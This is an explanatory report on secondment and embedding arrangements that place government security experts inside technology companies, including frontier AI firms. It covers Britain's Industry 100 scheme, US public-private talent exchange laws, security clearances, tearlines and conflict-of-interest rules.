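# Secondment and embedding of government security experts in technology companies

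## What secondment and embedding mean, and what they are for

A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for a host organisation but remains employed by their home organisation. Embedding means placing an outsider inside an organisation with a desk, a pass and regular access to its staff or systems, regardless of who employs them. Governments and technology companies use both to share security expertise. For example, a bank's malware specialist may spend a day a week at a government cyber agency, and an official may work at a company that foreign spies are trying to break into.

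Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. They have become candidates for such postings because their models are a target for state espionage, and because the agencies that know most about foreign spies keep much of that knowledge classified. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

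### Secondees, liaisons and inspectors

The UK Civil Service's *Civil Service Secondments* calls a posting inward when an outsider comes to work in a department and outward when a civil servant goes to work elsewhere. In both cases, the person typically stays on the home organisation's payroll and the host reimburses the cost. Postings last from several months to two years, and the Welsh Government (2026) also sets a two-year limit except in unusual cases. Terms for technical staff are usually shorter. The UK Civil Service's *Digital Secondments Programme* offers up to 12 months with a possible 12 more, and the start date depends on security clearance.

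Secondment differs from several similar arrangements. The UK government's *Talent mobility guidance* separates secondments from second jobs, from career breaks, during which the employer stops pay and benefits, and from loans between teams within the civil service. A visitor on a two-day tour sees what the hosts have prepared, and a consultant sells a piece of work, whereas a secondee joins the host's staff for a time and does what the host needs that month. For tax purposes, however, a secondment is treated like consultancy. Government Digital and Data, the British civil service's digital profession, tells employers in its *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024) that VAT applies to the refunded salary because the host counts as buying a service. Someone who leaves an agency permanently for a company job may bring the same knowledge as a secondee, but the agency can no longer call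 that person back.

Two other roles, the security liaison and the resident inspector, are not secondments in the strict sense, because the person continues to work for the agency. A security liaison is an official who passes threat information and security advice between an agency and a company but cannot compel the company to act. A resident inspector is an official stationed permanently at a regulated site, with legal rights of access and a duty to report breaches. Every American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors working full-time from an on-site office, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resident Inspector* page.

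People can move in three directions:

- Company to agency: under Industry 100, British firms send staff part-time to the National Cyber Security Centre, the NCSC.
- Agency to company: the NRC stations its inspectors at power plants, and American exchange programmes send federal staff into firms.
- Independent body to company: in October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, much the same access as its own employees.

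### What a person on the spot supplies

Documents and meetings already convey a good deal of security information, so a placed expert has to add something they leave out. Part of this is tacit knowledge, which staff use without writing it down, such as which alarm everyone ignores or who really approves a change at two in the morning. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety risks, applied this idea to AI in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that for many risks, a company's safeguards and working habits in handling a model matter as much as the model's characteristics. For example, a tester who receives only the finished model cannot find out whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo was working towards becoming an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but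 its point about monitoring seems right.

There is some evidence from American cyber security that slowness, lack of trust and limited access to secrets get in the way of sharing information about threats. For its report *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 14 agencies and seven outside bodies what made this sharing difficult. Thirteen of the 21 named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information, ten named slowness and eight named limited relationships. An official working inside a company could plausibly help with all three. A question could get an answer the same morning instead of waiting for the next briefing, and a security chief who would not tell an unfamiliar official about a half-understood intrusion might tell one they had worked with for four months.

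The GAO's counts show how many bodies mentioned a problem, but not how serious it was or whether seconding someone would solve it. The auditors grouped the agencies' ways of sharing threat information into 11 methods, from briefings to incident reporting, and posting an official inside a company was not one of them. The informal contact that builds trust, such as lunches, can also lead to capture, in which an official drifts towards the interests or outlook of the organisation they supervise.

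### Clearances, secure rooms and tearlines

A company cannot get classified information just by asking for it. A security clearance is a government decision, made after background checks, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. Individuals cannot apply for one on their own. In Britain the process for company staff typically starts with a government contract and a letter setting out which roles need which level, according to the UK Space Agency's *Clearance and Classification* (2025), a guide for firms and universities. The sponsor, usually a personnel officer or the company's security controller, opens the application. The sponsoring authority, not the individual, then owns the clearance, according to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. In the United States only a federal agency can start the process, and generally the same agency makes the decision,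 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). An AI company with no classified contract therefore needs a government agency that wants its staff cleared.

The UK government's *National security vetting* describes the country's vetting levels, which build on a baseline check of identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. Security Check is for people who need long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET material, or occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET material. Vetting staff check the person's full criminal record, credit history, employer's files and any records held by the Security Service (MI5). Developed Vetting is for people who need frequent and uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material. It adds a full review of the person's finances, inquiries with referees and a detailed interview, which usually lasts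 about three hours and covers loyalty, family, debts, past drug use, political views, foreign travel and hobbies.

American security clearances have three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much harm a leak would do. Leaking Secret information would be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security, and leaking Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". Information about intelligence sources and methods falls into a further category, Sensitive Compartmented Information, which requires stricter vetting. Officials judge applicants against 13 guidelines, including foreign influence, financial trouble and the handling of protected information. With few exceptions, only US citizens qualify, which could rule out the engineer a company most wants to put forward.

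Getting a security clearance takes months. In the 2019 fiscal year, the latest with public figures when the Congressional Research Service wrote, the fastest 90% of cases took an average of 125 days for Secret and 172 days for Top Secret, which is almost as long as a six-month secondment.

Even a Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to any particular document. The holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires that specific information. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide that RAND researchers wrote for the US government, lists the other conditions: a sponsored position that requires access, a signed non-disclosure agreement and any required security briefing. A clearance may also become inactive when its holder changes jobs, so a company that hires a former intelligence officer does not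 automatically gain someone who can read intelligence.

Cleared staff also need somewhere secure to read classified material. The UK Space Agency tells firms that staff may have to discuss higher classifications only in secure rooms managed against eavesdropping, lock their notes in a safe and use controlled email systems. The US equivalent of such a room, for compartmented intelligence, is a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The US government clears premises as well as people, and a worker on cleared premises still needs a personal clearance to handle classified material. A cleared engineer whose employer has no such room must travel to read a classified warning, and cannot then repeat it to the uncleared colleagues who would have to fix the flaw.

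Federal departments have the same problem. Officials at the Commerce, Justice and Defense Departments said they could not use threat information from classified sources to protect unclassified systems because their agencies had no means of transferring it to those systems, CyberScoop reported in *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds*. Justice Department officials told the inspector general that they lacked the facility clearance to receive the information.

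A tearline is a version of an intelligence report stripped of sources and methods, and is the standard way to share the report with people who have lower or no clearance. Suppose an agency learns from an informant that a foreign hacking group plans to use a certain software flaw against a certain company. The tearline can include the flaw and the target but leave out the informant. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, set the rules in a 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. Agencies must issue an unclassified tearline with raw threat reports that identify specific Americans, domestic targets or methods of attack, and must indicate how credible the source is. When one agency asks another for a tearline, the second generally responds within seven days, or within 24 hours if the request is urgent, and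 must justify any refusal.

The directive lets agencies leave counterintelligence information out of a tearline, and much of what a government knows about foreign spies trying to steal model weights probably falls into that category. Requests go from one intelligence agency to another, and the requesting agency may suggest wording to suit a particular recipient. A liaison who knows how the company's systems work could tell the home agency what to ask for and how to phrase it. This is a modest job, but it is hard to do from outside the company. The liaison's agency must also have standing to make the request.

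American rules let an agency head give emergency access to people who would otherwise be ineligible, so that they can respond to an imminent threat.

### Five questions that separate help from supervision

A government official working in a company's security team may be there to help the company, to watch it, or both. The job title rarely shows which, so it is more useful to ask who pays the official, who sets their tasks, who receives their reports, what powers they have and how the posting ends.

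Who pays the secondee is the easiest thing to find out, but it is less informative than one might expect. In an ordinary British secondment, the host reimburses the secondee's employer for the salary. Under Industry 100, the company keeps paying the salary, which the NCSC says is "to maintain independence", but the secondee's next promotion still depends on the company. Anthropic's conditions for its evaluators address the opposite risk, that the outsider comes to depend on the host. Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and should not rely on it financially or operationally.

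A posting's tasks help show what it is for. A secondee to the British civil service agrees objectives with the host department, which reviews progress against them, while an inspector works for the regulator throughout. A liaison has a more awkward position, because the company wants warnings and the home agency may also want to learn what the company is building. Government Digital and Data asks applicants to declare any overlap between their home and secondment roles as a possible conflict of interest, but for a security expert that overlap is usually the reason for the posting.

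An arrangement that looks like supervision can turn out to be weaker if it limits what the expert may report. A British secondee must not pass confidential information to the home employer, during the posting or after it, so in principle the host keeps what the secondee learns. An inspector, by contrast, reports serious problems to both the plant's operators and the regulator. METR's position at Anthropic was mixed. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts. Readers therefore got conclusions from an organization that had seen the evidence, but they could not check most of that evidence themselves.

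An inspector has much more power than a liaison. American rules, in the text on FindLaw, require a nuclear plant to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can follow up with enforcement. A liaison can only give advice, which the company may ignore, and the company can ask the liaison to leave.

The end of a posting matters because a person who hopes to be hired by the host, or who must return to the home employer, has a reason to be cautious. Governments respond with cooling-off periods, during which someone may not work for certain employers or on certain matters. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown servants* require officials to seek approval for outside jobs they take up within one or two years of leaving, depending on seniority. The rules also cover secondees into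 the civil service, but those who return to the same job do not normally have to apply, on the theory that the secondment agreement dealt with the risks at the start. So a secondee who goes straight back to a technology company with fresh knowledge of government business faces no waiting period, and the safeguards are the agreement, the duty of confidentiality and the Official Secrets Act.

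## Industry 100: company experts working part-time in Britain's cyber security agency

Industry 100 (i100) brings private-sector security specialists into the NCSC, the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that helps businesses and the public defend themselves against cyber attacks. Secondees spend at most a day a week there and keep their ordinary jobs. The scheme is about ten years old, so it offers some evidence of how much expert time companies will lend, and of what happens when a security vendor's employee works part-time inside an intelligence agency.

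### Origins and growth

The NCSC started the scheme in October 2016. The Paypers, a news site that covers the payments industry, reported that the agency expected to embed 100 private-sector staff by the end of the financial year in spring 2018, and expected industry to fund them. The staff would help identify threats and vulnerabilities and develop advice on fighting attacks. Agency representatives had told Reuters that Britain had been targeted by 188 cyber attacks in three months and that a major one was likely.

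Philip Hammond, the Chancellor, publicly launched Industry 100 in February 2017. According to UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, he wanted the secondees to test and challenge the government's thinking on cyber security, and said they could benefit from the experience when they returned to their organisations. On 29 August 2017 the NCSC was still advertising roles in investigating the security of internet-connected devices, in web application security and in the virtualisation of telecoms platforms (running a phone network's functions as software). These specialisms are narrow, which suggests that the agency wanted particular knowledge more than additional staff.

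In October 2025 the NCSC reported that 43 people had joined during the year and that the i100 community had reached 160, its highest number. That is 60% above the original aim, though seven years after the original deadline. If the NCSC counts only current secondees, the other 117 had joined in earlier years, so many had probably known their host teams for longer than a six-month posting would allow. The scheme was still running a year later, when the NCSC (2026) published its review of the twelve months to 31 August 2026 and its website listed Industry 100 among its schemes for industry.

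### One placement from start to finish

An engineer who protects control systems at an electricity company, for example, would apply by sending an expression of interest form and a CV. NCSC staff would then look for a team that could use the engineer's skills. If they found one, the engineer would have an informal chat with that team and could ask about the work. The employer's consent matters as much as the team's, because the company would lose some of the engineer's time while still paying for it.

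Once everyone agrees, the NCSC starts onboarding the engineer. Every i100 secondee needs a Security Check, the clearance that allows regular access to SECRET material, whether they come one day a week or one day a month. The NCSC therefore gets much less work for each person it vets when they come only monthly.

Christyn Cianfarani, who spoke for Canada's defence industry, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that secondees' work ranges from drafting white papers and developing software to acting as the link between their own organisation and the government on threats and intrusions (testimony on openparliament.ca). A timetable of one day a week or less probably suits the first two jobs better than the third, because an intrusion can't wait until the secondee's next day at the agency.

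The engineer still works at the electricity company on the other days of the week, so there is no real return at the end of the posting. The engineer can use what they learned at the agency in their company work, within the limits of secrecy. The part-time arrangement also makes Industry 100 easy for an employer to try. An employer gives up between 12 and about 46 days of a person's time a year, whereas a company that lends someone to the civil service through Government Digital and Data does without them for 6 to 12 months.

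An older secondment better shows what each side learns. Andrew Rogoyski was security sector lead at Roke Manor Research, an electronics engineering firm, when his bosses approached him about doing cyber security work in the Cabinet Office. The firm thought it needed to understand government better, and Rogoyski believed that big technology companies, not governments, were steering cyber security. In Civil Service World's *On the outside you think government is slow* (2015), he recalled telling officials "quite brutally" that they overestimated their influence. They assumed that Britain could sway technology companies, but these companies operate globally and have to balance the demands of many governments.

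Rogoyski told Civil Service World that the office used the information he contributed, and that what he learned helped him to run the cyber group at techUK, the technology industry's trade association. This is one person's account of his own posting, which predates the NCSC. It shows that a secondee can explain why a multinational might refuse a reasonable request from a British official, which threat reports do not cover. It also shows that a secondee's understanding of government can quickly become useful to an organisation that lobbies it.

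### How much work 160 part-timers do

The 160 secondees work part-time, so together they are equivalent to far fewer full-time staff. A full-time employee who works 46 weeks a year puts in 230 days. If all 160 secondees came one day a week, they would work 160 × 46 = 7,360 days a year, the equivalent of 32 full-time staff. If they all came one day a month, they would work 160 × 12 = 1,920 days, or about 8 full-time staff. The real figure lies between the two, depending on how many people chose each pattern, and would be lower if some of the 160 were no longer active.

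The government doesn't pay the secondees' salaries, but it still has to vet them, find them work and supervise them. A secondee who comes in twelve times a year also has to spend part of each visit catching up.

Cianfarani told the committee that the scheme helps to solve short-term shortages of specialised talent. That is plausible, though the scheme is too small to ease a general shortage. It lends the NCSC the equivalent of 8 to 32 people. *A UK cyber growth action plan* (2025), an independent report for the government by the University of Bristol and Imperial College London, estimates that Britain's cyber security sector employed 67,300 people in 2024. But an agency team with nobody who understands satellite navigation in airliners gains a lot from one person who does, even for a day a week. A few people can also make a difference in young fields such as AI, biometric authentication and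 post-quantum cryptography (encryption that should withstand quantum computers), where the NCSC says it has used i100 to add expertise.

The NCSC also talks to companies through Trust Groups, which bring together chief information security officers, the executives in charge of security at their organisations, from the same industry without requiring companies to lend an employee. The NCSC (2024) reported that nearly 300 of these officers took part. Over 70% of the British organisations in the groups had signed up to Early Warning, a service that alerts them to possible attacks on their networks. Regular meetings reach more companies for less effort if the aim is only to pass on warnings and hear about common problems, while secondment makes sense for work that someone has to do alongside the agency's own staff.

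### What the secondees achieved

The NCSC's main evidence of success is that its hosts rated over 80% of i100 secondees "valuable", "highly valuable" or "indispensable" to the agency's work. Secondees had the most impact in its national resilience mission. Energy overtook finance as the best represented part of critical national infrastructure, the systems and services the country cannot do without.

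The rating is encouraging but weak evidence. The hosts are the teams that took the secondees on, and they pay no salary for the help, so even a small contribution looks like a good deal. The NCSC also merged three grades into one figure, so "over 80%" could describe a year in which most secondees were indispensable or one in which most were merely valuable. Hosts may have given up to about 30 of the 160 secondees a lower rating or none, which seems a fairly ordinary result for part-time postings.

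A larger problem is that the ratings have no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether a team with a secondee did better than a similar team without one, or whether the NCSC could have got the same help from a consultant or a few phone calls. It would also be useful to know what the employers think, since they bear the cost. In August 2017 the NCSC said it was starting to collect feedback from the first participants and would publish it soon.

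The NCSC has cited better evidence for another of its programmes, Cyber Essentials, which certifies that organisations have basic security controls in place. It reported research from insurers that found organisations with these controls were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls and would probably have had fewer claims anyway, but the research does compare two groups and measure an outcome outside the agency. An equivalent study of Industry 100 might compare how quickly teams with and without secondees finished similar projects, or how often companies used what they produced.

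The agency's list of highlights for 2025 is more informative than the rating, because it names actual work.

- **Aviation:** secondees contributed to technical research into cyber risks in the aviation sector, including risks to satellite navigation systems.
- **Share and Defend:** they made what the NCSC calls "pivotal contributions" to this capability, through which the agency gives internet providers and other companies data about malicious websites so that they can block them. The secondees worked mainly on threat intelligence data and the sharing of indicators, the technical traces of an attack, such as a web address or the signature of a malicious file.
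- **Workshops abroad:** they helped to explain Britain's approach to public-private partnership to more than 15 countries, from Ukraine to South Korea.

Share and Defend is the most convincing of the three. An agency might send its list of dangerous web addresses in a form that a company's filters cannot read, or include so many harmless sites that the company switches the feed off. Someone who runs such filters can point out these problems while the agency is still designing the system. But "pivotal" is the NCSC's own word, and the agency did not say what the secondees changed or how many more attacks the system blocked as a result.

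An outsider's knowledge is also hard to replace in work like the aviation research. The workshops are a weaker example because, although they may have helped the countries concerned, they were about partnership with industry and so partly advertised the scheme that supplied the speakers.

### Competitors and vendors

Cianfarani told the Canadian committee that Industry 100 does not separate its industrial partners, so staff of companies that may compete work with each other, and with officials, on "neutral territory". This is a large part of the scheme's appeal. If the same criminals attack two banks, analysts from both can compare what they saw, which the banks would not readily do by contacting each other directly.

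Secondees may also learn things that would be useful to a competitor, such as that a rival has suffered an intrusion or still relies on a product with a serious flaw. The usual duty of confidentiality on British secondees works reasonably well for documents, but less well for a hunch about which rival is struggling, because a secondee can act on a hunch without disclosing anything.

Secondees from security vendors pose a harder problem, because the NCSC's decisions affect their employers' sales. Suppose a secondee from a company that makes fingerprint readers helps write guidance on biometric authentication. That person knows months before any competitor what the agency will recommend. Without leaking a draft, the secondee can go to a product meeting the next day and argue, for good technical reasons, for the design that will match the guidance. The NCSC would find this very difficult to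 detect, and the secondee might not even notice doing it.

A vendor can also gain from the agency's name. The researchers from Bristol and Imperial interviewed or held roundtables with 93 people, including company founders, vendors, security chiefs and officials. Participants considered relationships and association with trusted brands, especially the NCSC, among the most valuable aids to commercial success. They also said that most security buyers are cautious and stick to established or well-known suppliers, and that winning a government department as an early customer can be critical for a young company. A regular place at the NCSC could therefore easily be worth more to a small vendor than the salary it pays its employee for those days.

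Employers pay their secondees' salaries, which the NCSC says is "to maintain independence". Secondees therefore do not depend on the agency for their income, and the agency is not buying a service from their companies. The arrangement does not stop a vendor from profiting, since the vendor pays the secondee. The agency's overview of the scheme contains no specific rule on competitors or vendors, and refers applicants to a separate page on joining for details.

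Security clearance covers part of the gap. The UK government's *SC guidance pack for applicants* says the checks help officials reduce risks and deal with potential conflicts of interest. United Kingdom Security Vetting's *Existing clearance holders* tells people who already have clearance to report changes in their circumstances, including loyalties or personal relationships that could conflict with their work. That instruction suits an official whose spouse joins a defence company, but it suits an i100 secondee badly, because the secondee's other loyalty was there from the start and is the reason the NCSC wanted them. Vetting also mainly looks for people who might betray secrets, and a vendor's employee who would never do that can still favour the employer's products.

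Other British schemes have more specific rules about commercial conflicts of interest. The UK government's *Commercial Interchange Programme*, which answers companies' questions about an older exchange of staff between government and business, states that taking part gives a company no advantage in bidding for government work, and that no exchange will relate to a procurement in which the company is or was involved. All parties also have to complete risk assessments. A similar rule at the NCSC would keep a vendor's employee out of decisions to buy that vendor's products. It would not cover the employee's work on guidance, which can affect far more spending than a single contract because many organisations follow it.

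UKRI's *Managing conflicts of interest of EPSRC-seconded staff* covers academics and others who work part-time for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder. Secondees declare their interests every year and may not use confidential information from the posting in their other role. Meeting minutes record any declared interest and any action taken. This last rule is probably the most useful for a cyber agency to adopt, because if guidance later turned out to suit one vendor especially well, an auditor could check who had attended the meetings.

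Divided loyalty can also harm the employer. A secondee who acts as the link between their employer and the NCSC during an intrusion may know more about the damage than the employer has chosen to tell the government. Companies probably accept this risk because the NCSC is not their regulator and cannot fine them. Under the scheme, companies help the agency and get some benefit in return. The NCSC directs the secondee's work during the secondment, but the scheme gives it no power to inspect the employer.

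### Offshoots and imitators

The NCSC also created a lighter version of the scheme, called Cyber League. Computer Weekly reported that it would suit people who have knowledge to share but cannot commit the time that Industry 100 requires. NCSC's *Cyber League* requires organisations to play a prominent part in the British cyber security and threat intelligence sector and to provide security products or services to customers in the UK. Every participating organisation therefore has a commercial interest, but each may send only three volunteers, which at least prevents one vendor from dominating the group. The agency then invites those whose expertise and access suit a particular piece of work. Raj Samani, chief scientist at the security company Rapid7, welcomed the League as a way to improve information sharing in an industry that shares less than criminals do.

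The Home Office's Joint Security and Resilience Centre has also sought secondees from industry, as techUK's *Opportunity to support the work of the Home Office JSaRC* shows. The centre's job was to help government and British security suppliers work more closely together, so the conflict between public advice and private sales was, if anything, more direct than at the NCSC. The centre may simply have been following a habit among British departments of borrowing security staff from industry, rather than copying Industry 100, since Rogoyski's posting to the Cabinet Office came before Industry 100 existed.

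There is more evidence of foreign interest in Industry 100 than of other countries copying it. Cianfarani explained the scheme to the Canadian committee by comparing it to Canadian companies placing their staff in the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to GCHQ. The comparison presented the scheme as a model Canada could follow, though it was more an explanation than a detailed proposal. The NCSC has also presented the model to officials from many other countries at its workshops.

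The report from Bristol and Imperial instead recommends "safe havens", places with their own equipment and data where several groups could rehearse attacks and test solutions together, and which would be open to people without security clearances. Participants would avoid the vetting that every i100 secondee has to go through, so the havens could admit foreign engineers, students and small companies that cannot spare anyone for months of paperwork. But they could not handle classified intelligence about foreign spies, which may be the information that matters most to a company those spies are targeting.

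### Which way people move

Industry 100 moves people only from companies into the agency. The British government also sends its own staff to companies, but the published examples come from outside the NCSC and GCHQ. In *A Digital Fast Stream Secondments Journey*, Islam (2026) describes spending six months in a commercial company as part of a training scheme for civil servants, and reports gaining confidence and skills from the posting. Defence Digital's *Secondments* (2024) introduces Joseph Lanzon, a member of the Royal Air Force who took a secondment through a programme the armed forces run with industry partners to improve digital skills.

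Both postings were mainly training for the person who went. Neither was meant to bring classified warnings to a company or strengthen its defences, which is what a government would want from an official inside a frontier AI company. Industry 100 shows that companies will lend specialists for years at their own expense, and that an intelligence agency can vet them and give them useful work. However, its placements bring company staff into the agency, and none has required a company to open its systems to a government employee, as placing an official in its security team would.

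## American exchange programmes that send government staff into companies

American law already allows agencies to post government staff to companies, which Industry 100 does not offer. Since 2016, civilian employees of the Defense Department have been able to work in a private company for up to four years while staying on the government payroll, and Congress gave the intelligence agencies a similar power in 2019. Both laws also let company staff work in agencies. An agency could therefore place a security expert in a frontier AI company without new legislation, but it would need a volunteer, a company willing to sign an agreement, and a way to ensure the volunteer did not break the criminal laws on conflicts of interest.

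### The legal routes

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow and lend staff. Congress meant it mainly for exchanges between levels of government. It covers state, local and tribal governments, universities and nonprofits, but not for-profit companies, according to *Trading Places* (2021), a study by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service and the consultancy EY. An official could probably use the Act to join METR, which is a nonprofit, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

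Exchanges with companies need separate permission from Congress, which has given it to only a few agencies. The Defense Department runs its Public-Private Talent Exchange under section 1599g of title 10 of the US Code. The intelligence agencies can use section 3334 of title 50, which since 2024 has directed them to focus on certain fields, including AI and cybersecurity. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so its staff could in principle use either law, though the terms differ.

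| | Defense Department | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Length of posting | 3 months to 2 years, at most 4 years in total | 3 months to 2 years, at most 5 years in total |
| Government service the official owes afterwards | Twice the length of the posting | At least the length of the posting |
| What an official who breaks the agreement owes | All expenses of the assignment | "Nonsalary and benefit expenses" |
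| Company staff doing work reserved for officials | Forbidden | Allowed if the agency's head asks in writing |
| Limits on company staff contacting the agency later | Congress removed the main one in 2025 | Still in force |

Two laws, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§1599g Public-private Talent Exchange* and *§3334 Intelligence Community Public-private Talent Exchange*, require a written agreement between the agency, the company and the employee for each posting. The agency or the company can end the posting at any time and for any reason, so a company can send a government employee back if it dislikes what they are noticing.

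The home organisation pays the salary, whether a company lends an employee to the government or the government lends an official to a company. A company that lends an employee may not add the salary to its bill for a federal contract, although intelligence agencies may reimburse small firms. A company that hosts an official gets the work for free, whereas the host pays in an ordinary British secondment. The saving is attractive to a start-up and trivial to a frontier AI company, but in either case a competitor might ask why the government is providing an expert for free.

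The Department of Defense's *Information Paper* (2025) limits the exchange to permanent staff who are experts in their field and hold grade GS-12 or above, roughly the level of an experienced specialist. After the exchange, they return to their old job or a similar one. Before they go, the department must ensure that colleagues can cover their work and certify that their absence will not harm its mission. For a small team that tracks one foreign hacking group, this condition could be harder to meet than any of the ethics rules.

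The Department of Homeland Security's Exemplar Program is narrower. It lets technical staff from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, spend up to six months at a company as training. They must then work for the government for three times as long as the posting lasted, the longest requirement relative to posting length among the programmes that the Partnership for Public Service compared.

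### Outside pay, financial interests and commercial secrets

An official who goes to a company remains a federal employee, with a federal employee's legal duties. Under the exchange statutes, company staff who go to an agency count as its employees for the purposes of several criminal laws in title 18 of the US Code.

Section 209 makes it a crime to take pay from anyone except the government for doing a government job. Read alone, it would seem to bar company staff from working in an agency on a company salary, but the exchange laws expressly provide for that salary. They would not cover a special bonus for what the employee achieves at the agency. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules in the executive branch, warned that company staff in agencies may have "divided loyalties" because they keep drawing a company salary. When an official works in a company, the government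 is still paying for the work, so the company should not give the official shares, even if everyone else on the team normally gets them.

Section 208 bars officials from taking part in a specific government matter, such as a contract, if it affects their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, an employer or an organisation with which they are discussing a job. A company's engineer working at an agency must therefore stay out of any contract the company is bidding for. An official posted to a company faces fewer restrictions because the host is not the official's employer, unless the official owns shares in the host or starts discussing a job with it. Section 208 also generally does not cover broad policy, so someone barred from choosing between two AI products may still be able to advise on whether the agency should buy more AI.

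Section 207 restricts people after they leave government. A former employee may never contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence a specific contract or case that they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their official responsibility in their last year. Senior officials also face a one-year limit on lobbying their old agency. These rules do not stop anyone from taking a job, unlike the cooling-off rule for some bank examiners.

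In December 2025 Congress removed section 207 from the rules that apply to company staff on the Defense Department's exchange. The *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026), which the department published under its current name, the Department of War, gives the example of an engineer who spends a year there. According to the fact sheet, the old rules barred the engineer from communicating with the former office for one to two years after returning to the company, and many experts declined because of this risk. Now the engineer can talk to former colleagues immediately and "freely". The example oversimplifies the old law, because most of section 207 depends on which matters a person worked on and whom they represent. But the department is probably right that the rule put companies off. It is also right that the engineer returns with useful relationships, though a competing contractor would object to them.

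Section 1905 makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and similar business information that they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. An official who moved from one AI company to another could be prosecuted for telling the second how the first protected its model weights.

The exchange laws are stricter for company staff, who may not even see trade secrets that would be commercially valuable to their employer. The Partnership for Public Service's *Exchange Programs’ Ethics Guardrails* (2021) lists a similar ban in an information technology exchange that lapsed in 2007. Such a rule could keep a lot of information from AI company staff. For example, an engineer from an AI company could join an agency that tests models but could not see confidential results for a competitor's model.

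The exchange laws bar an official from using government information to help the host company, but not from telling the home agency what the company is doing. Section 1905 may not protect the company either, because an agency could argue that an internal report is an authorised disclosure. An American AI company that wants the confidentiality a British host can expect would need to write it into the agreement, and an intelligence agency may not want to sign.

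### An NSA analyst in an AI company

Suppose an NSA analyst who studies foreign hackers joins an AI company's security team for twelve months, and in the third month the company bids to supply the NSA with an AI model.

The analyst or the NSA first has to choose which law to use. The Defense Department's law would require two years of government service afterwards, and the intelligence law one year. The intelligence law seems the better fit because its agreement must include rules on handling classified information. Neither law lets the analyst brief uncleared colleagues, so if the analyst recognises a hacking group's methods in the company's logs, most of the security team would still have to wait for a tearline, a version of the intelligence sanitised for wider release.

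A company does not have to withdraw from a bid because it hosts government staff. Under the intelligence law, taking part in an exchange does not by itself create a conflict of interest for the organisation. If the facts of a particular posting and contract do create one, the agency must have a system to avoid, neutralise or reduce it. *Trading Places* recommends writing a "firewall" into the exchange agreement so that the host gains no business insight from the posting.

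A firewall would keep the analyst away from the people writing the bid. The analyst could not tell them what the NSA plans to spend or what its evaluators dislike about a rival, because federal procurement law protects bid information and the exchange agreement forbids using non-public information for the company's benefit. The analyst also could not argue the company's case to the NSA at a meeting, because section 205 generally prevents federal employees from acting for outsiders in dealings with the government, even unpaid.

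An NSA analyst's ordinary work at a company bidding for an NSA contract can raise a harder problem than leaks. Suppose the analyst helps the company redesign the controls on who can copy its model weights, and the company cites those controls in its bid as a reason to trust it. Even if the analyst leaked nothing and never spoke to the bid team, a competitor could fairly object that the NSA had helped improve a product it was about to judge. The exchange laws don't settle this. The NSA could offer equivalent advice to every bidder, or keep a record of the analyst's tasks for the people awarding the contract. Moving the analyst to a company that isn't bidding would be safest, but few companies build frontier models and most of them probably want government customers.

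After returning to the NSA, the analyst should stay off the panel that evaluates the company's bid, even though no one on the panel will know as much about the company's security. If the analyst saw a serious weakness that the company left out of its bid, a firewall protecting the company's confidences would also keep the panel from learning about it. The parties would do better to agree on an exception for serious weaknesses before the posting starts.

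The company might then offer the analyst a job at several times a government salary. An analyst who left government immediately would owe money, but under the intelligence law the debt seems to exclude salary, which would be most of the cost of a year's posting. A frontier AI company could easily cover the rest. Section 207 would still apply to the analyst, since Congress relaxed it only for company staff on the Defense Department's exchange. It would bar the analyst from some contacts with the NSA on the company's behalf, but not from joining the company's security team.

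### How many people have gone, and what they achieved

The official descriptions of the two main exchanges do not give participant numbers, but the limits on related programmes suggest they are small. A separate cyber and information technology exchange, which Congress authorised in 2009, may include at most 50 Defense Department staff at a time, and quantum technology exchanges may have at most ten participants per programme.

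The intelligence agencies' exchange with companies took years to begin. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Public-Private Talent Exchange Pilot* (2022) described placements of 6 to 12 months at financial organisations for officers with at least five years' experience. The agencies were still working out how to host company staff. Federal News Network's *Intel agencies look to build skills through public-private talent exchange* later described a first cohort going to space companies, with AI among the fields planned for later, and openings for company staff at two agencies. It gave no number for either group.

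Individual cases on the defence side are easier to find. *Up-and-Coming Yuma Test Center Employees Share PPTE Program Experiences* (Henderson, 2026) describes two employees of an Army test centre on six-month exchanges, one of them at the technology company Invariant. A Google cloud engineer moved in the other direction, joining the office of the Air Force's chief technology officer in September 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF welcomes industry partners to HQ development program*. These exchanges were mainly for training, like the British postings to companies.

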